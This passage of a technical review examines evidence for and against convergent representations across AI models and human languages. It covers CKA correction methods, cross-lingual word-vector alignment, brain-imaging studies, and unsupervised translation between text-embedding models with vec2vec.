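One cause of inflated CKA scores is width, meaning how many numbers each vector contains. Random vectors in a space with very many dimensions are nearly all at right angles to each other. In two unrelated wide spaces, every item is thus about equally unlike every other item, and CKA counts that as agreement. For independent random vectors with d numbers each, linear CKA on n items is about d/(n + d). That is 0.5 if d equals n, and 0.89 if d is eight times n, the most extreme ratio in Huh and colleagues' comparison. Width also inflates CKA when two models do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove,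 for a simple random model with a shared signal, that CKA on a fixed set of items approaches 1 as the vectors get wider, however weak the true similarity is.

Neighborhood agreement is much safer. If two spaces are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbors in one space has a chance of k/(n - 1) of being among the k neighbors in the other, so the expected score is

k/(n - 1)

With k = 10 and 1,024 items, the nearest-neighbor overlap expected by chance is about 0.01, regardless of how many dimensions the spaces have. Huh and colleagues found an overlap of 0.16, which is well above chance.

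Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score by luck, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects raise their scores even if their representations aren't converging.

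To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs so that each picture gets a random caption, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After a few hundred shuffles they take the score that only 5% of the results exceed, τ, and compute

corrected score = (s - τ) / (1 - τ)

where s is the original score. Anything below τ becomes 0. A score of 0.6 with a τ of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

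They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, or 48 pairs for Procrustes, which takes more computing. Then they checked how closely similarity follows the language model's ability, before and after the correction:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA (version that already corrects for bias) | 0.65 | -0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
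| Neighborhood agreement, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighborhood agreement, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correction largely removes the growth in global similarity but leaves the trend in neighborhoods almost unchanged. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above the shuffled data on both kinds of measure, so the global similarity was not all chance.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items and depends on exactly how close they are. With the narrowest setting, most pairs of models scored no better than chance. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are near each other, but not on how near, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They think it refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since a shared global shape would also imply shared neighborhoods.

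### What happens with millions of items

If a test set has only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbors are the nearest 1%, and some of them may not be very near. A picture of a car might have another car as its neighbor just because there are few cars to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a million items and then with 15 million. With so many items, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so both matches are good but they are different items.

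Agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. With a million items, better language models no longer tended to agree more with vision models at k = 10. When Koepke and colleagues instead kept k at 1% of the test set's size, both the agreement and the trend persisted.

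The result that survived the correction is not really local, because it uses ten neighbors out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues argue that the neighborhoods Gröger and colleagues found to be shared are rough categories, so the local and global results may both reflect the same coarse overlap.

In experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, Koepke and colleagues found an RSA score of 0.75 between language and vision when they kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model. Adding all the other directions lowered the score to 0.55. Those directions aren't noise, because two vision models agree on them, and so do two language models. CKA hardly changed, since the three strongest directions already account for 80% of its weight. Longer captions raised agreement between language and vision up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, but it leveled off well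 below the agreement between two vision models.

The link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models also looks weaker in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and extended the trend line fitted to the 19 that Huh and colleagues used. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' agreement worse than guessing their average would. It still had some predictive value for two tests closer to plain text prediction. Koepke and colleagues didn't also scale up the vision models, which might be part of the reason agreement levelled off.

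When they gave each caption up to 12 generated pictures, neighborhood agreement fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but RSA and CKA barely changed. A picture's nearest neighbors were now other pictures for the same caption, which the measure counted as disagreement, so the fall reflects the measure more than the models. The drop with larger test sets isn't the same kind of artifact, because agreement between models of the same type stayed fairly stable as the test sets grew.

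### Links without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to the Aristotelian reading. Neighborhood agreement differs from measures such as CKA in two ways. It is local rather than global, and it ignores distances. When one survives and the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason.

To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they connected all the items with the set of links that has the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, then counted how many links two models share. In the four-word example, the tree is dog-wolf, wolf-tea, tea-coffee in both models, so the overlap is complete. On the same 204 pairs and 1,024 items, after the shuffling correction, this overlap also rose with model size. It closely followed neighborhood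 agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

That closeness is a little suspicious because, if no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, so at least half of its links are local. The result shows that agreement on links extends beyond lists of ten neighbors, but calling it "global" overstates the evidence for a shared global layout.

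You and colleagues then made the models agree on distances as well. They gave each shared link a weight:

weight = e^( -|log D₁ - log D₂| / τ )

D₁ and D₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and a smaller value of this τ makes the comparison stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 with τ at 1, 0.39 with τ at 0.1, and almost zero with τ at 0.01. With τ at 0.01, only 5.8% of the original agreement remained for neighbors and 5.5% for the tree.

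Some of this drop is inevitable, since a stricter test always lowers the score. The rise in score with model size also flattened as the test got stricter, both locally and globally, which is more informative. So the main division seems to be between links and distances. But these results all come from the small test set, and Koepke and colleagues' objection to using ten neighbors out of 1,024 applies here too.

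### An explanation from the defenders

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, try to explain why neighborhoods match better than global shapes. They suppose that each object has a small set of attributes, which are the same for every model. A model represents an object by adding up one vector per attribute, and each model has its own vectors, attribute weights and noise. "Dog" and "wolf" share many attributes, so they end up close together in every good model, though how close depends on that model's weights.

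They tested this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split each vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features typically agreed more across models than the original vectors did, which supports the idea of shared attributes. The account might also fit the results on larger test sets, because the finest distinctions would depend on each model's own weights.

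Bangachev and colleagues also dispute the explanation of width. In their data, the attribute vectors of wider models are closer to right angles, though the models' vectors in general are not. Wider models may therefore separate attributes more cleanly, which would make their similarity real. The correction would still hold, because the shuffled scores come from the same models with the same widths and so directly measure how much similarity mismatched pairs produce, whatever the reason.

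### Existing, growing, and being true of the world

The dispute involves three separate hypotheses: that independently trained models share some structure, that they share more of it as they improve, and that this structure is true of the world.

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue that a shared structure exists but reject the inference from it to a Platonic level of reality. In one study they review, researchers matched images to category names with no paired examples, using only the relations within each space. They got 51.1% right on a set with ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. In another, a simulated learner had to match two new words to two new pictures. It succeeded about 80% of the time when it knew about 21 concepts and about 90% when it knew 83. These results would be hard to explain if the spaces had nothing in common, but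 they concern small sets of fairly distinct things, where even rough agreement between the spaces can produce many correct matches.

Whether the shared structure is growing depends on the measure. Among the models Huh and colleagues tested, agreement on the nearest 1% of items rose with ability, even after correction for chance. The evidence for growing agreement on distances, or on fine detail between images and text, is weak.

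Agreement between models can't establish that a structure is true of the world. If enough writers repeat that bulls hate the color red, separately trained models may well place "bull" near "red", and their agreement would be evidence about the writers. Ramidi and Scharp note that a shared structure could also come from the algorithms that make the embeddings, the way human brains process information, or the conditions of life on Earth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures don't by themselves show that models represent reality. It also offers a more modest reading, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever produces their data. Huh and colleagues say something close to this in their mathematical section, where an "event" may be just a label that links observations.

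The less Platonic explanations should not make models harder to read, because human readers already partly know a structure that comes from human brains and human lives.

### What carries over to text alone

Most of these experiments compare language models with vision models. Differences between what a picture and a caption convey don't affect comparisons of two language models, because both can process exactly the same text. The problems of width and depth would still inflate the measured similarity, because they come from the measures.

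The collapse in larger test sets doesn't seem to carry over to comparisons between language models. When Koepke and colleagues compared two sizes of OpenLlama, the single nearest neighbor was the same in both models for 59% to 62% of captions, and this held as the test set grew to a million. These two models are closely related, so they are a favorable case. But the order of distances between verbal descriptions of photos in the same category was also similar across different families of language models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. On the Wikipedia items with long generated descriptions, RSA between language models was 0.92 to 0.99. With the original short captions, it fell to 0.75 for one pair from different families.

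Language models that read the same detailed text agree on much more than broad categories, and the RSA scores suggest that they roughly agree on the order of distances too. This is considerably better evidence that models recover a shared structure than anything in the comparison with images. It still doesn't show that a rotation or a linear map connects their representation spaces, since RSA uses only the order of distances.

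Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found more agreement on the more frequent ones. The pattern fits noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is a hundred times rarer would have ten times as much noise. Frequency seems to matter here because it determines how well each model has learned a word, which is a different effect from the one that worried people in the LessWrong thread. Agreement measured on common words may therefore overstate agreement on technical terms and rare names.

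All these language models also learned from overlapping collections of mostly English text, so their agreement could come from meaning, from patterns specific to English, or from the documents they share.

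## Whether different languages and speakers share one structure of meaning

If language models share a structure of meaning only because they all learned from mostly English text, that structure belongs to English and not to human language in general. Researchers can check this by comparing languages directly, using simple word vectors, dictionaries, surveys and brain scans.

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, contrast two views of what such a comparison should find. On the universalist view, people have most everyday concepts before they learn words for them, so words like "river" and "sad" should match closely across languages, and any differences should be random. On the relative view, a vocabulary is a set of categories that developed within a culture, so even everyday words may differ, and they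 should differ less between languages whose speakers have more in common.

### Translating words by matching spaces

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors separately on English and Spanish text. They noticed that the vectors for "one" to "five" formed much the same pattern as those for "uno" to "cinco". They fitted a linear map from one space to the other, using the 5,000 most frequent words and their translations. To translate a word, they multiplied its vector by the map's matrix and chose the word in the other language with the closest vector. They tested this method on the next 1,000 most frequent words.

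When Mikolov and colleagues mapped English word vectors to Spanish, the closest Spanish word was the correct translation 33% of the time, or 53% when they trained the vectors on billions of words. Choosing the Spanish word with the most similar spelling was correct only 13% of the time. Accuracy was lower from English to Vietnamese, at 10%, partly because Vietnamese had many synonyms and only an exact match with the dictionary counted. Some wrong answers were still close in meaning, such as "kilometers" for "millas" (miles) and "dictatorship" for "imperio" (empire). Mikolov and colleagues attribute the similarity between languages to all of them describing the same real world, in which, for example, a cat is an animal smaller than a dog.

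This method still needs a dictionary of 5,000 words. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) removed that requirement in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. They started with a rough rotation of the English vectors and trained a network, the discriminator, to distinguish rotated English vectors from Spanish ones. At the same time, they adjusted the rotation to make the discriminator fail. This can work only if the cloud of vectors is lopsided enough for one rotation to fit better than the others, since a perfectly round cloud would look the same after any rotation.

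Next, they collected frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbors across the two languages, treated them as a dictionary, and computed a better rotation from them with the Procrustes method. They also had to deal with hubs, which are vectors that lie close to a great many others and so come up as the translation of far too many words. Instead of plain cosine similarity they used

score(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) - r(x) - r(y)

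where r is a word's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the other language. Suppose the rotated vector for "cat" has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with a hub whose r is 0.65, and 0.66 with "gato", whose r is 0.50. We can ignore r(x), which is the same for both. The hub then gets 1.40 - 0.65 = 0.75 and "gato" gets 1.32 - 0.50 = 0.82, so "gato" wins.

With 200,000 possible answers for each word, this method was about as accurate as one that used a dictionary, at least for similar languages:

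| From English to | Correct without a dictionary | Correct with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |

The program matched English words to Spanish words without any information about which pairs corresponded, so it must have used the arrangement of the vectors.

### Where the matching fails

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran the same method on languages that Conneau and colleagues had not tried. They also tested an easy way to help the method, by starting it from words spelled the same in both languages, such as many names.

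| From English to | No help | Starting from identical words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 83% |
| Hungarian | 45% | 47% |
| Turkish | 33% | 39% |
| Greek | 0% | 43% |
| Estonian | 0% | 31% |
| Finnish | 0% | 28% |

The right-hand column shows that English and Finnish have something in common, despite the zeros. About one run in ten also succeeded without help, doing as well on Greek, Estonian and Finnish as on Turkish. So a usable rotation exists, but the search usually misses it. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar problem for pairs such as English and Japanese, where earlier methods also got 0% because the first rough match was too poor for the later steps to improve.

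Even with help, though, matching English with Finnish reaches only 28%. Grammar may explain some of the gap, because Finnish has more than ten cases, so one English noun corresponds to many Finnish forms, each with its own vector. Matching Finnish with Estonian, which has a similar grammar, reached 30% without any help.

Mismatched texts cause as much trouble as distant languages. Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish word vectors on Wikipedia, European Parliament proceedings and medical documents. The method worked when both languages' vectors came from the same kind of text and scored close to zero when they didn't. It also scored 0% on English and Spanish Wikipedia when the two sets of vectors were trained with different algorithms. Neither failure can be due to the languages, since English and Spanish match well when the kind of text and the algorithm are the same.

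Another of their tests shows that even the best match is loose. They took ten random samples of frequent English nouns and linked each noun to its nearest neighbor, then did the same with the Spanish translations. The links were identical in only one sample. So a rotation can find about four in five Spanish translations even though many nearest neighbors differ between the two spaces.

### Meanings that share a word

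Dictionaries offer evidence that doesn't depend on word vectors. In Lakhota, a language of North and South Dakota, the word "wi" can mean sun, moon or month. If many unrelated languages use one word for the same two meanings, people probably find those meanings similar.

In *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015) looked up the words for 22 basic meanings, such as sun, water and stone, in dictionaries of 81 languages from different families and regions. They recorded what else each word could mean and linked any two meanings that shared a word. The links formed three groups, one around water, one around stone and mountain, and a looser one that included sky, fire, wind and day.

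To test whether this pattern is universal, Youn and colleagues grouped the languages by region, climate, terrain and whether they had a literary tradition. For each group, they built a tree that puts closely linked meanings on neighboring branches. The trees resembled each other more than trees with shuffled labels did, and they differed no more than trees built from random groups of languages. The researchers concluded that the structure comes mainly from universal features of human thought and language use.

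The first result is better supported than the conclusion. For 56% of all sets of three meanings, the trees for the Americas and Oceania differed on which two were closest. With random labels, they would differ on about 67%, so the agreement is real but modest. Trees from randomly chosen languages differed about as much, so the data were noisy and a moderate effect of climate or geography could easily have gone unnoticed.

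Liang, Xu and Ran (2024), in *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*, gathered a larger collection of 11,841 senses of words for 60 basic concepts in 61 languages. The word for "foot" also means the leg or the sole in 32 of them, and the word for "heart" also means a center in 13. But the word for "water" can also mean the slope of a roof in Spanish and the tip of an elephant's trunk in Bengali. The collection leaves out senses that require knowledge of a particular culture, such as the Chinese use of "fire" for a health condition, so it probably makes languages look more alike than they are.

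### Which meanings align

Thompson and colleagues compared 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages, using word vectors from each language's Wikipedia. They measured how closely a word's similarities to its neighbors match those of its translation. "Beautiful", for example, has similarities of 0.55 to "colourful", 0.53 to "love" and 0.51 to "delicate", while the French "beau" has similarities of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 to the translations of those words. To calculate the alignment of "beautiful", they correlated the two languages' lists of similarities for the word's closest neighbors and averaged the results over both directions of translation.

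| Words | Alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| numbers, units of time and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| food | 0.42 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather, branch | 0.12 |

These figures look low partly because the measure is noisy. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with English, using two different collections of text, the average was only 0.53. By that standard, 0.37 for "dog" indicates fairly good alignment, while 0.12 for "feather" is still low.

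The ranking of words by how well they align across languages fits poorly with the universalist view. Feathers and branches are much the same everywhere, but words for them align far worse than number words, even though counting in tens is a cultural invention. Thompson and colleagues suggest that number and kinship words align well because they form tightly organized systems with few dimensions. Once a language has words for "mother" and "son", gender and generation largely determine where "daughter" and "grandmother" fall in the semantic space.

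Languages also aligned better if their speakers lived closer together or had more similar cultures, which the researchers measured by 92 traits unrelated to language. The effect of culture remained when they controlled for distance and common ancestry. Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36% of the variation in alignment. The relative view predicts these results, which conflict with the conclusion that Youn and colleagues drew from shared words.

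In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) studied the same 22 basic meanings, this time with word vectors. For 20 of them, languages spoken closer together had more similar arrangements, and for six, so did languages spoken in similar natural environments.

Their main study covered 35 languages, using Wikipedia in each language and essays by 38,500 people taking the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Since the test takers all wrote in English and answered the same questions, the researchers could compare speakers of different languages without translating anything. Essays by people with the same native language were still more alike than essays by people with different ones. This "semantic accent" was weaker, but still present, in writers with high scores.

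Lewis and colleagues then grouped words into clusters, such as foods or body parts, and correlated the distances between words across languages. Distances within a cluster matched better than distances between clusters. For example, the relation between "bread" and "cheese" is more similar across languages than the relation between food and religion. Separately trained models show a similar pattern, matching more closely in which items are neighbors than in overall layout. The difference between languages is smaller than the title's "global variability" suggests. In the essays, the correlation was higher within clusters by an average of only 0.058, but it stands out statistically because it was very consistent across pairs of languages.

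The two teams disagree about concrete words. Lewis and colleagues found that concrete meanings such as "food" vary less across languages than abstract ones such as "injustice", while Thompson and colleagues found no such relationship. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to method. They sampled 10,000 words and compared each with all the others, whereas Thompson and colleagues chose words from 21 areas of meaning and looked only at each word's 100 nearest neighbors. Both results could be right, since concrete words might keep their place in the overall layout while their closest associations vary from culture to culture.

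### Good, strong and active

In the 1950s, psychologists tried to measure meaning by asking people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as soft to hard or kind to cruel, a method called the semantic differential. The ratings are strongly correlated. For instance, people who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind. Three underlying dimensions therefore capture most of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) reports that researchers have found roughly the same three dimensions in a wide variety of countries and cultures.

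Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline looked for this structure in the table of starting vectors that a language model uses before its first layer. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences:

axis = average of ( vector of positive word - vector of negative word )

For the scale from bad to good, the pairs would include "good" and "bad". A word's cosine similarity to the axis serves as the model's rating. The researchers compared these ratings with those that 1,750 Americans gave the same words in a survey. Across 28 scales, the correlations for 301 words ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

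The relations between scales matched even better. Each pair of scales in the survey has a correlation, such as the one between soft-hard and kind-cruel, and each pair of axes in the model has a cosine similarity. For Gemma 3 12B, these two sets of numbers had a correlation of 0.76. The model's main dimension was clearly evaluation, and its third was roughly activity. Its second was closer to "vibrancy" than to potency, and ran from "plain" to "spicy".

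Starting vectors are closely related to classic word vectors, so this result might have little to do with what happens deeper in a model. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison on activations from the middle layers. They gave two Llama models prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a word, and averaged the activations. With 360 words and 32 scales, the correlations with human ratings ranged from above 0.3 to above 0.8. Again, only the first dimension, evaluation, matched its human counterpart one to one, although the three dimensions together spanned much the same space as the human ones.

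The geometry also affects what the models do. Kozlowski and Boutyline used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior in a chosen way. When they pushed a word toward "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call it "soft". Such side effects were larger for pairs of axes with higher cosine similarity.

This is unusually direct evidence that a structure measured in people also exists in a model's internal states. But the structure is coarse, because knowing that a word is good, weak and lively doesn't tell us whether it is "puppy" or "picnic". The first three dimensions explained more than 45% of the variation among the axes in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger. If the axes were unrelated, the figure would be about 9%, but over half of the variation still lies outside these three dimensions. The survey also covered only Americans,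 and each rating is an average over about 24 people, which hides how much they disagreed.

### One model for 21 languages in the brain

Brain scans can show whether speakers of different languages respond similarly to the same kind of content. A study of 45 languages, summarized in Scimex's *From Arabic to Ukrainian*, found that all of them activated similar brain areas. This doesn't establish that they share one structure of meaning, because two languages could activate the same area and still arrange meanings there quite differently.

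*A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Neuroscience on 23 November 2026, reports a more demanding test. An earlier short paper, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025), describes the design. People in a scanner listened to a passage in their native language. The researchers ran the same passage through a multilingual language model and fitted a linear function to predict brain activity from the model's vectors. They fitted it on all but one of 12 languages and tested it on the one left out. In a second study, they tested nine further languages using functions fitted on the first 12 languages or on earlier English data.

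The predictions carried over almost completely to other languages. According to the study's preprint, the correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged about 0.23 when the function came from the same language and about 0.22 when it came from others. Both correlations are low, but they are nearly equal, so very little of what the function could predict was specific to one language. Word length and word frequency didn't explain the result, and de Varda and colleagues found no evidence that similar grammar or sounds did either.

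There are good reasons for caution, however. Each language had only two or three participants. The multilingual models already place translations close together, and the transfer worked best with the models that do this best, so part of the shared space comes from the models used to measure it. The first study also predicted activity averaged across the brain's language network. That average could rise and fall with a story's content in every language without showing whether the brain represents "dog" and "wolf" as similar. The preprint's abstract was more careful than the published one, linking the shared component to a shared meaning space only tentatively.

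Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) reports that people who read stories in both English and Chinese represented meaning in largely the same way in both, with smaller systematic differences between the languages. Another team recorded single neurons in the hippocampus and found no cells that act as one-to-one translators, according to Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* The pattern of relations among concepts, however, stayed the same across languages. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* notes that this study had only four participants, all speakers of English and Spanish. Bilinguals are also more likely to show a shared structure than two people with no language in common, because someone who learns Chinese after English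 can attach the new words to concepts they already have.

### Why languages agree as much as they do

Taken together, the evidence points to one loosely shared structure with many local versions. There are at least four possible reasons for the shared part, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| People live in the same world | Words for things that exist everywhere align best, and different environments cause differences |
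| People have the same kind of body and brain | Agreement is about as strong between distant peoples as between neighbors |
| Cultures influence each other | Agreement fades with distance and with cultural difference |
| The texts are translations or cover the same topics | Agreement depends on the texts and disappears when they are unrelated |

The last explanation is the most worrying for anyone who relies on word vectors. Søgaard and colleagues call Wikipedia "a near-parallel corpus" because its editions cover much the same topics. When Conneau and colleagues matched English and Italian words without a dictionary, they got 66% right with vectors trained on Wikipedia and 45% with vectors trained on general web pages. Most of the gap came from the texts, since changing the training algorithm made only a small difference.

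Still, similar texts can't fully explain the agreement between languages. Using different kinds of text lowers agreement even within English, so a poor match between English medical documents and Spanish parliamentary speeches is weak evidence about the two languages. The links between meanings that share a word come from dictionaries, and the semantic differential comes from people's ratings, so neither depends on matching texts.

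Solid evidence supports cultural contact as an explanation of the differences, because the languages of similar cultures align better even after researchers control for distance and ancestry. Contact explains less of what distant languages have in common. Its effects can also be hard to separate from those of a shared world, since neighbors tend to have the same weather and animals as well as the same traders and missionaries. Liang and colleagues point out that some double meanings that look universal could have spread from English.

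The shared world explains concrete cases well, such as the grouping of meanings around water, but it doesn't easily explain the poor alignment of "feather" and "branch". Shared bodies and brains more naturally explain evaluation, potency and activity. Whether something is good for us, stronger than us or about to move would matter to any human, and none of the three is a kind of object in the world. But if shared bodies and brains explained everything, geography wouldn't predict alignment as well as it does.

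The best way to distinguish these explanations would be to compare languages whose speakers have had little contact with the rest of the world and have written about their own lives without translating anything. But matching word vectors takes a lot of text. When Søgaard and colleagues cut their English and Spanish Wikipedia data to 1.1 million sentences each, accuracy fell from 81% to 47%, and few isolated communities have written even that much.

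## Translating between text-embedding models without paired examples

Researchers can match English and Spanish word vectors without a dictionary partly because both languages have limited vocabularies, and most words in one have a counterpart in the other. Whole texts are harder to match because two collections of a million passages may have none in common. Jha and colleagues showed with vec2vec that translation between text-embedding models can work even without shared passages.

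They imagine someone who has a database of vectors from an unknown model. This person can't run the model and knows nothing about its design or training data, only that the vectors represent texts and which language the texts are in. But the person can run a second model on any text. The task is to turn each vector in the database into the vector the second model would have given the same text.

Jha and colleagues base their hope that this is possible on the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that neural networks with "the same objective and modality, but with different data and model architectures" will "converge to a universal latent space", so people can learn to translate between their representations "without any pairwise correspondence". Modality means the type of data, such as text or images. Huh and colleagues had already hypothesized that such a match exists,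 and the strong version adds that people can find it. It doesn't require distances to be the same in each space, because the translation can be any learnable function. On their project page, Jha and colleagues make a stronger claim, that all encoders (text-embedding models) "learn nearly the same representations".

### How vec2vec learns a translation

vec2vec consists of several small neural networks. An input adapter A₁ takes a vector u from the first model into a shared middle space, a common network T processes it there, and an output adapter B₂ takes the result into the second model's space:

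F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

A second pair of adapters, A₂ and B₁, translates in the other direction, giving F₂. The same networks can also map a vector into the middle space and back to its own model's space, which gives R₁(u) = B₁(T(A₁(u))). The networks are all nonlinear, so they can bend a space as well as rotate or stretch it.

Training adjusts them to reduce four losses at once. The adversarial loss makes the translated vectors look right as a group by requiring the translator to fool a discriminator, as in the matching of word vectors without a dictionary. Jha and colleagues use four discriminators, two for the models' own spaces and two for the middle space. But a translator could pass this test and still be useless. Suppose it swapped the regions for cooking and football texts. If the two regions had the same size and shape, the vectors as a group would still look right.

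The reconstruction loss, the squared distance between R₁(u) and u, keeps the middle space from losing information. Without it, the networks could send every embedding to a single point in that space, and no discriminator could tell the two models' embeddings apart.

The cycle-consistency loss is the squared distance between F₂(F₁(u)) and u, so it is small only when translating a vector into the other model's space and back returns nearly the same vector. This still doesn't rule out the swap of cooking and football, because F₂ could swap them back.

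To catch such swaps, vec2vec needs the pairwise loss, which Jha and colleagues call vector space preservation. It keeps the relations among texts the same after translation:

( uᵢ · uⱼ - F₁(uᵢ) · F₁(uⱼ) )²

The formula printed in the paper compares dot products pair by pair across two unrelated sets of texts, which would make little sense, so this version is presumably the intended one. A text about nutrition starts out close to the cooking texts. If the translator moves the cooking texts to the football region and leaves the nutrition text where it was, the dot products between them change and the loss rises.

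### Where it works and where it fails

Jha and colleagues took their texts from Natural Questions, a collection of people's search queries with answers from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, they trained vec2vec on two disjoint sets of a million 64-token passages, one set per model. They tested it on 65,536 other passages in batches of 8,192. For each passage, they translated the first model's vector and ranked the second model's vectors for the whole batch by how close they were to the translation. Top-1 accuracy is how often the second model's vector for the same passage came first. The mean rank is that vector's average position, which would be about 4,096 by chance.

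From gte, a model built on BERT, to gtr, which is built on T5, the top-1 accuracy was 91% and the mean rank 2.6. The average cosine similarity between the translation and the right vector was 0.75. That last number is less impressive than it looks. Jha and colleagues also tried optimal transport, a standard way to match two sets of points, and made its task easier by giving it both models' vectors for the same texts in shuffled order. It reached a cosine similarity of 0.70 with a mean rank of 3,064, so it had hardly matched anything. Vectors in these spaces have a large component in common, and even a wrong guess points in roughly the right direction. Accuracy and rank are much better guides:

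| From → to | No translation | vec2vec | vec2vec on tweets | vec2vec on medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte → stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gte → e5 | 100% | 99% | 91% | 54% |
| granite → gtr | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| gte → gtr | 0% | 91% | 95% | 12% |
| granite → gte | 0% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| gtr → e5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |

The first column shows top-1 accuracy on Natural Questions when the researchers compared the raw vectors directly. Between gte, stella and e5, it is already close to perfect. All three are built on BERT, and they seem to have kept much of its coordinate system through their later training. Six of the 20 translation directions are between these three models, so they are weak evidence for a universal space. The other 14 are between models with different base networks. In those, vec2vec found the right passage 82% to 100% of the time, while raw comparison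 found nothing.

The last two columns show how the same translators, trained on Natural Questions, did on unfamiliar kinds of text. Most of them did well on a set of 800 tweets. On 8,192 medical records, eight of the 14 directions between different base networks scored between 1% and 13%. That is still far better than guessing, which would be right about once in 8,192 tries, and even the worst translator gave the right record a mean rank of 1,414. Hospital notes resemble each other more than passages on random topics do, but these were distinct enough that comparing the raw vectors of gte and e5 identified 98% of them. Translating with vec2vec reduced that to 54%, so it damaged a match that already existed.

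Translation to and from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, was uneven. Accuracy was 72% from CLIP to granite, but 1% or less between CLIP and either gte or e5, in both directions. The researchers also translated captions from granite into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 photos. The right photo was among the first 16 results for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when CLIP embedded the captions itself. This is a modest but real success, since granite had never processed an image.

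Translation worked better in the one test with a larger model, Qwen. Between Qwen and gte, the right passage ranked first about 90% of the time in both directions, though this time among 1,024 candidates.

vec2vec also needs a fair amount of data. When Jha and colleagues kept a million gtr vectors but only 10,000 from gte, accuracy fell to 1%. With 50,000 it was 81%, and with 500,000 it was as good as with the full million.

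The training is unreliable. In 15 attempts to translate between two models with the same base network, 14 reached 80% accuracy, but only three of 15 did so between unrelated models. Jha and colleagues therefore ran the training several times and kept the best run. Each run usually took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Someone with no paired examples couldn't measure accuracy and would need another way to choose the best run.

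Because most attempts fail anyway, their test of the separate losses is only weak evidence that the parts it removed were essential. From gte to gtr, removing any one of the cycle loss, the pairwise loss or the discriminators in the middle space reduced accuracy to 0% and brought the mean rank to about chance. (They didn't try removing the reconstruction loss.) But keeping every loss and skipping the tuning of the settings had the same effect.

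### Doing the same with a near-rotation

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the discriminators and neural networks with a single matrix. The method first subtracts each model's average vector and scales all vectors to the same length. It then sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters. The two sets of texts don't overlap, but they should share recurring themes if they come from the same source.

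Next, it has to find out which clusters correspond, using only how similar the clusters within each model are to each other. Suppose the first model has clusters for cooking, baking and football, and the second has three unlabeled clusters:

| First model | Similarity | Second model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooking and baking | 0.8 | Y and Z | 0.8 |
| cooking and football | 0.1 | X and Y | 0.1 |
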